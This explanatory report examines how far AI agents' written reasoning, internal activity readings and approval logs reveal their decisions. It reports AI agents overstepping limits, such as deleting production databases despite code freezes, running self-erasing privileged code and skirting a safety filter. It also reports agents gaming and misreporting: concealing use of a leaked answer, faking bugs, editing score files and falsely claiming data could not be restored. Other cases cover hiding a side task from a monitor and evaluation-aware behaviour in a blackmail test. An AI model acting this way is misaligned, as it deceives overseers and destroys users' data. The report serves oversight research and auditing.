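In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see several models' reasoning during part of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the training runs. OpenAI found no measurable difference between the scores of graders with and without access to the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI retrained the smaller GPT-5.4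 Instant without the error and got the same score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him. He explains the remaining concern with a hypothetical case in which the model wrote about seeking power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down only in those. Since 1.5% of all runs were affected, this would be 15 runs in a million. Training could remove those passages without changing the monitorability score, because the tests would not cover them. He puts the chance that the training suppressed something this concerning at roughly 3%.

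Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the scoring system for three models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) and went unnoticed for a long time. A company that rents a model can't check for such errors, so it depends on the provider to find and disclose them.

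Redwood's reviewer notes that even when graders can't see the reasoning, training on final outputs alone can change it, and new models may inherit habits from older models' outputs. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

A model's design might also affect its reasoning. A looped model passes each word through the same layers several times, which lets it do more computation for each word it writes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of this design in Astra alarmed safety experts. They mainly feared that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

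The evidence so far doesn't support blaming the looped design by itself for low monitorability. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) raised the number of loops in a small model from its default of four to eight. The model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions when prompts told it not to mention the hint. But the score did not drop consistently on five of the eight tasks, and looped models did not score systematically lower than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

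Their score leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get full marks. The models are also small by current standards, at 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Extending the result to Astra would be unwise in either direction.

### Did the agent really consider asking a manager?

The refund agent may never have seriously considered asking a manager, even though a director would naturally read its sentence about a manager to mean that it had and decided against it. The agent might have refused no matter what it had written about exceptions, just as many of Zaman and Srivastava's models kept their answers after the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots.

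The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks and examined a group of runs in which it was more likely to attack targets outside the permitted scope. According to OpenAI, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning in every one of these runs, yet often went on to break it. The reasoning showed that Astra could recognise the limit, but a reader could not have relied on that to predict that Astra would stay within it.

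The retailer would learn more by comparing many runs. If the agent's reasoning mentions a manager in 300 refusals but the agent never consults one, it probably doesn't take asking seriously as an option. If it consults a manager in 60 similar cases, asking is a real option, and the retailer can look for how those cases differ from the desk case.

The written reasoning can also leave out an alternative that the model came close to choosing. In a hint experiment, the researchers know that the model would probably have given another answer without the hint, but its reasoning may present the hinted answer as if no other had been close. Likewise, the refund agent could have nearly approved the request and refused only because of a small difference in the customer's wording, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the tests described here measures whether a model came close to choosing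 an option it rejected. OpenAI's process tests come closest to measuring this, but they use tasks with few valid solutions, while an agent can refuse a refund for many reasons.

Defenders of written reasoning reasonably reply that hard tasks force a model to write down more of what it uses. A person can add 7 and 5 without paper but needs it to multiply two long numbers. If a model needs its text as working space in the same way, it has to write the important steps there. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues (2025) with the distinction between reasoning that carries out a computation and reasoning that only rationalises an answer.

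OpenAI found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, and that Astra does not seem able to hide reasoning that a task requires. Hint experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions, where a model can adopt the hinted answer without working anything out, so they probably understate how much written reasoning reveals on harder tasks. The Hugging Face attack was a long, hard task, and the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

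The refund decision is easy, and the agent can compare 33 days with 30 without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may not contain the cause of the refusal. A board can therefore expect to learn more from the reasoning behind a long piece of work than from the reasoning behind thousands of quick decisions about customers.

More tasks are also becoming easy enough for models to complete without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task models can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. If the retailer's provider moves the refund agent to a newer model, reasoning that used to mention the manager may shrink to a line or disappear. The retailer could detect this by comparing how many transcripts contain little or no reasoning before and after the change.

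## Reading a model's internal activity as a check on its written reasoning

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59, it answers 95. If the user then asks how, it describes the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method. One set of steps estimated the sum, another worked out that the last digit had to be 5, and the model combined the two.

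The model's explanation describes how people add, which it presumably learned from text about arithmetic. The answer was right, and nothing suggests an attempt to hide anything. But a director who asked the refund agent six weeks later why it had refused could get a similarly sensible-sounding explanation that has little to do with what happened.

### What researchers read

For each token of text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates the list. The model uses the final list to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Researchers with access to the model can copy the list at any layer. A person can rarely interpret a single number, but patterns across many numbers correspond to concepts such as "France" or "cheating".

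If h is the list at one layer and v is the pattern for a concept, a simple measure of how strongly the concept is present is

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ.

The methods differ mainly in how they find v. To train a detector, called a probe, researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as prompts that mention a test and matching prompts that don't. The average difference between the model's internal numbers on the two sets can serve as v. A probe takes little compute, but it detects only what researchers thought to look for, and it may pick up information that the model contains but doesn't use.

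A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a few patterns at a time, out of a very large collection. Researchers call these patterns features. The network learns the features without anyone specifying them in advance, but a person or another model then has to give each one a label, such as "strategic manipulation", by looking at the texts that activate it most.

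Anthropic also trains a version of its model, called an activation verbalizer, to turn the internal numbers for one token into a short written description. Its output is the easiest to read and probably the easiest to trust too much, because it can include made-up details.

None of these methods alone shows that a concept affected what the model did. Researchers test that with steering, in which they add the pattern to the internal numbers, or subtract it, while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes.

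### Two cover-ups by a coding agent

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It cites a case in which an agent cheated and then adjusted its answer to look plausible. The details match an episode in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks. METR had the models' raw written reasoning for its assessment, but it relied on Anthropic for the readings of the model's internal activity in this case.

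The episode came from an internal session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an early version of the model. The agent had instructions not to read certain database records, because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The agent submitted that answer without saying how it had found it.

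| Step | What the agent did or wrote | What the internal readings suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The search | Ran a query that was too broad | No concerning features were active, which fits an accident |
| The answer appears | Noted that it now had the data | Features for cheating and privileged information; a "point of no return" feature |
| The excuse | Reasoned that it had not meant to see the answer | Features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" |
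| The submission | Widened the margin of error so that it looked "tight but not implausibly tight" | Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation |

Most of the evidence against the agent is in the second column. Anyone who read its written reasoning would have found the remark about the margin of error. The readings of its internal activity are more useful for the first step, where they support the explanation that the agent found the answer by accident. A company would respond differently if the agent had gone looking for the answer, but the action log shows the same query in both cases.

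In the other episode, the readings are evidence against the agent's stated reason. The agent needed to edit files it had no permission to change, so it put code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges. It designed the code to remove itself afterwards and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that this justification is technically plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active as the agent ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection". The agent had also called its own method "sneaky", so here too there was some warning in the text.

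Details of this episode have already changed in retelling. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* places the self-erasing code in a task about a cryptographic puzzle and attributes the description of the cleanup to an "activation vector". The description came from a verbalizer, which is a model that writes text, so it could be invented. A director who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect this, because a vector sounds like a measurement.

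### What would count against Anthropic's interpretation

A feature can be active because a model is reading or writing about a subject, whatever the model intends. Anthropic discards such cases when it screens transcripts, including those in which the model is writing fiction. In the first episode, the agent was already writing about how its answer would look when it made the submission, so the features for avoiding suspicion may reflect those words and add no independent evidence of a motive. A fair comparison would be an agent that had not seen the answer but was choosing a margin of error that reviewers would accept. If the same features were active there, they would be much weaker evidence of a motive in the first episode.

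In a third session, the tools also gave conflicting results. A safety filter stopped an agent from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The agent agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, although the text mentioned neither. But the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate and leaving the setting to the user as "the right call". To explain the conflict, Anthropic suggests that the features represented bypassing a check, but not a sense that this was wrong. That may be correct, but a board that had seen only the features would have concluded that the agent knew it was misbehaving.

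Steering also gave a reason not to assume that a feature active during an act drove it. An agent that lacked the credentials to sign a piece of code searched the memory of a running program for them, and a feature labelled as unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When Anthropic strengthened that feature, the agent was more likely to stop and refuse. Anthropic thinks such features can make a forbidden act more tempting when weakly active and trigger a refusal when strongly active.

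Emotional labels are just as hard to interpret intuitively. Strengthening patterns for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made an early version of the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, apparently because it deliberated less. Strengthening patterns for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

Anthropic describes no steering experiments on the two cover-ups, so the evidence there is correlational. The company chose both episodes because they were concerning, and it says it hasn't seen this behaviour in the final version of the model. The best evidence for Anthropic's interpretation is that the features and the verbalizer's output agree at several moments and are consistent with what the agent did. This evidence makes deliberate concealment likely in the first case, where the agent's own words already suggested it, and somewhat less certain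 in the second.

Internal readings should be most valuable when the written reasoning shows no sign of harmful behavior. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers instructed models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts at realistic settings, the highest rate for any model Anthropic had tested. With more room to reason, earlier models mentioned the side task on nearly every attempt, while Mythos Preview kept its reasoning on the main task.

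### Words the model has ready but does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding concepts of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal patterns that a model could easily put into words, whether or not it does. They measure how a small change in the internal numbers at one layer affects the numbers at the last layer, for the current token and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix for each layer:

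J = average of ∂h(last layer, later token) / ∂h(this layer, current token).

Multiplying the internal numbers by J estimates their effect on the numbers at the end of the model. The model's usual last step then turns the result into a ranked list of words. The researchers call this procedure the Jacobian lens. Because of the averaging, a word ranks highly if the model is generally disposed to say it, even if the current text gives it no reason to.

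In one test, researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens they used to read the model's internal activity showed "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

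The patterns the lens picks out make up at most 10% of the variation in a model's internal activity, but they affect its answers more than that share suggests. In a further test on 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues split each unspoken concept into the part the lens could read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. The 28% figure fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from returning to the readable part at later layers. For reasoning of this kind, the lens seems to find much of what the model uses.

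The researchers also applied the lens to recorded misconduct. An agent that had failed to find a bug decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens before the agent had written anything about deception. Another agent was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the agent typed the false figures.

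In one staged test, a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has been having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When researchers removed its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, which matters to a board that relies on a provider's safety tests. The model still didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs.

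Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits. The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate, and readers can't make sense of some of its lists. The model can also do routine processing without using the patterns the lens detects. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was continuing a Spanish passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, but when they asked it to name the passage's language, it answered French. They warn that training could make a kind of misconduct so routine that it no longer shows up in the lens, and they do not claim that the lens is enough for monitoring.

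For the refund, the lens might show "manager" or "exception" when the agent refuses. That would be better evidence that the agent had the alternative in mind than a sentence in its reasoning. If neither word appeared, that would be only weak evidence that the agent hadn't considered it. In one experiment, a model had to repeat its last choice or switch, and the lens strongly showed only the option it was about to take, although the prompt named both. An option that an agent nearly chose could also be missing. Comparing 33 days with 30 may also be so routine that it doesn't show up in the lens at all, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks this will happen with.

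### Cheap detectors during a run, slow analysis afterwards

Studying a model's features and running experiments takes too long for live monitoring, so companies use probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, explains that probes need little extra computation because the model already produces the internal numbers they read, and the only added work is running the probe.

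Suppose, for illustration, that each list contains 8,000 numbers and the model performs 100 billion multiplications per token. A simple probe on one layer would add 8,000 multiplications per token, less than one ten-millionth of the model's total. OpenAI's estimate of 20% for its monitoring is much higher because other models also have to read the transcripts.

Google's researchers also found that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones, and that training them on long inputs costs more than ten times as much for similar results. This matters more for a coding agent, whose run can fill hundreds of pages, than for an agent handling short refund tickets. The probes are designed to detect harmful requests from users, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a probe would catch an agent misbehaving on a harmless request.

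False alarms are harder to judge than cost. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and measured the peak strength of features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude models then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

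A threshold set this way controls the amount of review work but doesn't control the error rate. Each feature will flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, whether or not any of them contain misconduct. If 20 features acted independently, together they would flag about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). In the earlier illustration of a million runs with 10 bad ones, a single feature would flag about 10,000 runs. The threshold also doesn't show how many bad runs fell below it.

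Some alarms also point to a fault in the agent's environment. One flagged agent had to delete files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, and the most useful response was to repair the test.

Later analysis can be much more thorough, because researchers can choose the moments that matter, compare several tools and test causes. In its work on destructive actions, Anthropic cut recorded sessions off just before the act and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. The retailer's provider could do the same with the refund, weakening the internal pattern for the 30-day limit or for the customer's angry tone and counting how often the agent still refused. The results would be stronger evidence of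 what tends to cause such refusals than the agent's own account. But the work takes specialists and a good deal of computing, so a company could do this for a few disputed decisions but not for every ticket.

### What somebody would have to keep

A retailer that rents its model can do neither kind of reading. Even if the provider shared the internal numbers, the retailer would need features, probes or a verbalizer made for that model. Companies that run an open-weight model themselves are better placed. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on such a model.

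Storing the internal numbers for every run would be expensive. In a model with 80 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer, each token takes 1.28 megabytes. A run of 50,000 tokens would take 64 gigabytes, while its text would take about 200 kilobytes.

It is far cheaper to keep the text and recompute the numbers when a dispute arises. The provider feeds the recorded text back through the same model, which produces nearly the same internal activity. It doesn't have to worry that the agent would act differently the second time, because the text of the run is already fixed. For this to work, somebody must have kept:

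- every token the model received or produced, including hidden instructions, tool results and the written reasoning in full;
- the exact version of the model, with the software and numerical settings that ran it;
- the probes, features or verbalizer for that version, with their thresholds and reference data.

The retailer might be able to keep some of the first item. The provider holds the others, and providers often replace models. OpenAI's encryption of the main model in the Hugging Face breach would have kept METR and Redwood from running this check too.

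### Why these readings have no error rate fit for a court

To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need cases where they know the right answer by other means. A laboratory, for example, can check a blood test against samples it prepared itself. Nobody has an independent record of whether the coding agent meant to conceal its cleanup, so nobody can say how often a reading of "concealment" is mistaken.

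Researchers can partly test these methods by building models with known faults. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model trained to write malicious code, and the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary prompts. But because such faults are artificial, a detector that finds them may do worse on misconduct that arose by accident.

A result for one model may not hold for the next version either. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so a feature that reliably accompanied deception in March could mean something slightly different by June. A provider would have to repeat the validation for the exact version in dispute. Even if it tested a reading on 30 runs with known causes and got every one right, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. The same limit applies to an auditor who reads a sample of runs.

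The closest figure to a false alarm rate in the Mythos Preview card is for a different question, whether the model silently believed it was in a test. The verbalizer's output indicated this belief in seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use. If all seven were mistakes, the rate would be about 0.3%. But Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher when more is at stake, and a separate probe for the same belief agreed with the verbalizer only weakly. An expert witness who relied on one of these tools would have to explain why the other often gave a different result.

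Usually, only the provider would also be able to produce the reading, and it may be a party to the dispute. METR's assessment doesn't solve this problem. METR acknowledges that it did not design its pilot to provide robust accountability, and it let companies redact non-public information or withdraw without public notice. A court would need an independent expert with access to the same model version and tools, and the right to publish a result the provider disliked.

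## Coding agents: approval requests and a deleted database

Coding agents offer the best evidence on whether an agent consults anyone. Many must ask the user before a risky step, and the companies that sell them count the approvals and refusals. The request usually goes to the developer who set the task, whereas the alerts about OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach went to security staff. If the developer approves a request without reading it, the log will still show that the agent asked and a person agreed.

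### What triggers a request

With manual approval, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, but not before it reads or searches files. The user sees the command and can approve it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking. Manual approval was the default until August 2026, when new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans switched to automated review, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users can still choose manual approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. It must ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as fetching a web page.

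Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without an approval request. Many of these rules cover every Python script. A Python script can do almost anything, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing every command.

Auditors therefore need to know where each permission came from. If a developer clicked "don't ask again" in March and the agent deleted a folder in June, the log might show the deletion as permitted even though nobody had reviewed it. A useful log entry would record the exact command, the times of the request and the answer, and whether the answer came from a person, a standing rule or an automated reviewer. Proving which person answered would also require a signed approval.

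### How often people approve, interrupt and switch approval off

Anthropic has published two sets of figures on Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and counts interruptions by turn. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted by the user. The August announcement of the new default adds figures on individual requests.

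| Measure | Result | Sample and period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% after about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | The same users |
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% | Not stated; published August 2026 |
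| Plans that users reject | 39% | Not stated; published August 2026 |
| Sessions that start with permission checks off | 25% | Interactive sessions; published August 2026 |

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee the agent, but instead of approving each step, they watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Most interruptions also don't stop something dangerous. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

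The agent also stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 500,000 completed turns, it stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

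A board would also want to know how often the agent should have asked and didn't. Anthropic's counts can't show this, and the company cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Similarly, if the furniture retailer learned that its refund agent consulted managers 400 times last quarter, it still wouldn't know how often the agent should have consulted them and didn't.

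### What a 97% approval rate can show

An approval rate mixes the quality of the agent's proposals with the attention of the people reading them. Let b be the share of requests that a careful reviewer would refuse, c the share of those that the actual reviewer refuses, and w the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses anyway. The approval rate is then

1 − [bc + (1 − b)w].

A 97% approval rate could come from perfect reviewers if 3% of requests were bad. It could also come from reviewers who refused only 15% of bad requests and no good ones, if 20% of requests were bad, or from reviewers who refused 3% of requests at random when hardly any were bad.

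Anthropic's other figures suggest that inattention is part of the problem. Users reject plans 13 times as often as individual commands, so they do object to some of what the agent proposes. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design, and preference matters less for a command that lists the files in a folder.

Planted requests give better evidence because they measure c directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

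The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make automated review the default. But even if ordinary users caught such commands at several times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they could still miss about half.

The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If ordinary users caught 13.6% of bad requests and refused nothing else, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of all requests were bad. Anthropic thinks most requests are for safe, routine commands, so either users are more attentive than the testers or most of their refusals have little to do with danger.

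A company could run this test on its own staff by planting harmless requests that look dangerous, along with ordinary ones for comparison. If staff refused 14 of 100 dangerous-looking requests, the true refusal rate would probably be between about 8% and 22%, which is precise enough to show a serious problem.

The time spent on each request would also help, but Anthropic's reports don't give it. At 250 words a minute, a developer needs about ten seconds to read a 40-word command, so an approval after one second means they didn't read it. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that they did, since they may have been away from the screen. The company could also count how many approved actions somebody later had to undo.

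### Letting another model review the action

Both companies now offer to pass risky requests to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, searches, file reads and edits within the project go through without a check. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flagged. A blocked agent has to look for a safer way to continue, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it must go back to the user.

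Codex sends an action for review when it would go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

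The reviewer's approval rate was 99%, compared with 97% for people using Claude Code. Yet in OpenAI's tests the reviewer caught about nine in ten overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes beyond what the user authorised. The products and tests differ, but the comparison shows that an approval rate is weak evidence of how good a reviewer is.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for an earlier version of its classifier, and Trębacz and colleagues report error rates for Codex.

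| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 by Anthropic staff | 0.9% of requests that OpenAI staff had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Other dangerous actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 0.7% of synthetic cases in which planted text misdirects the agent |

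These numbers don't show which product is safer, because Anthropic used real overeager actions and OpenAI invented its own. With only 52 cases, Anthropic's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.9% may include some correct denials, because it counts denied requests that people had approved, and people often approve requests without reading them.

Anthropic reports that its second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Even a dedicated reviewer with access to the user's own words has difficulty establishing whom the agent asked and what they agreed to.

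In the study with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, because the testers rejected only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people out, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

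Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The two companies give their reviewers different material. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier also performed worse on overeager actions when it had the fuller record. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its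 hidden reasoning. Neither reviewer therefore checks the agent's written reasoning, so companies that want it checked need a separate monitor.

Under automated review, a board can expect to find in the records that another model, rather than a person, reviewed nearly all of the agent's risky actions. In OpenAI's illustration, a person would have had 720 requests to answer under manual approval and had three under auto-review. The denials are worth counting and reporting, since there are few enough for somebody to read. Directors should also ask which actions still go to a person, because Anthropic recommends that users continue to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves.

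### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr counted 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies in the lost records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on any changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

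Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and posted its replies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted running unauthorized commands, said it had panicked when database queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database.

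| Question | The agent's explanation | What other evidence established |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It deleted the database with unauthorized commands | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted production data |
| Why? | It panicked at empty query results | Nobody confirmed this; Masad said an agent in development should never have been able to delete production data |
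| Whom did it ask? | Nobody, although it needed approval | Masad acknowledged the problem with the freeze and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan |
| Could Lemkin get the data back? | No | Yes, the rollback worked |

The agent's claim about recovery was the easiest to check. The Stack quotes Replit documentation saying that a rollback includes database changes, and Masad described the backup as a "one-click restore", according to Dhaka Stream. The claim was also the most dangerous to believe, because Lemkin might have started rebuilding a database that he could have restored. Accounts differ on who restored the database. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

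SaaStr calls the statement a lie and accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. Lemkin allowed that the agent may not have known about the recovery options. The false statement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. At first, the difference matters little to the owner of the data, who should try the rollback either way.

The agent's account of its motive is harder to assess. A query log could show whether the database had returned empty results just before the deletion, but no log could show whether the agent panicked, which is an explanation a person might give for a rash act. The agent also said it had destroyed "months of work" on a nine-day-old project, though some of the data may have been older.

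Masad's explanation was more useful because it identified something Replit could fix. The agent could reach the production database while working on the development version of the app. Replit began automatically separating development from production, a change that works whatever the agent's reason was. Replit was still building the planning mode to enforce a freeze, which suggests that the earlier freeze had depended on the agent obeying an instruction.

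### What had changed by April 2026

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The agent was working on a test system when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, so a developer watching the session would have had almost no chance to interrupt.

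This time, the company that received the command published it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the request on Railway's behalf and explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. Railway could see the request and check the token's permissions itself, so none of this depends on what the agent said.

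The approval record is less complete. Crane cites Cursor's published promises about guardrails and human approval, and his project had rules against destructive commands. But he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running a command, or whether anyone had given it standing permission. Without knowing this, an outsider can't tell whether Cursor's system for requesting approval failed or was switched off.

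Crane, too, believed for a time that recent data was gone. He found only a three-month-old backup, restored it and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had separate disaster backups elsewhere and later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. The dashboard hid the way to recover the data, as an agent's statement did in the Replit case, so directors shouldn't assume that a conventional system's display is always right either.

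Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the interface would have the same delay. Like Replit's separation of databases, the delay limits the damage without relying on anyone to notice a bad request.

Such fixes protect only the customers of the company that makes them. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database. Backups restored only part of the data. This happened a year after Replit had started separating its own test and production environments.

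### An explanation requested afterwards is new text

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied with a list of the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and hadn't checked. Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised treating some details with caution because the chatbot had reported them itself.

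The Verge is right to be cautious, for a reason that applies to every such confession. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model receives the text of the session, followed by the question, and writes a new passage. It has no separate memory of making the decision. Claude likewise described the school method of addition after reaching its answer another way. The model can quote or summarise its earlier written reasoning if that is still in the session, but if the product has removed it, the model has to infer a motive from the remaining text, much as any other reader would.

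When the model answered Crane, the session presumably contained his rules, the deletion and his angry question. A model could list the broken rules from these whether or not it had ever guessed that the volume belonged to the test system. A company could test how much such a confession adds by giving the same text to a fresh copy of the model, or to a different model, and asking for an explanation several times. If a model that didn't delete anything also writes that it guessed, the confession is poor evidence that the original model did. If the reasons change between attempts, they can't all be the cause of the deletion.

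These explanations are still useful as leads. The agent may point to a file, a token or a command that an investigator would have taken an hour to find, and the investigator can then check it against the log. An unprompted report can be even more useful because it comes sooner. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case, taken from a since-deleted Reddit post, in which Claude Code deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes and told the developer to stop and read its message. The developer could check the report by opening the folder.

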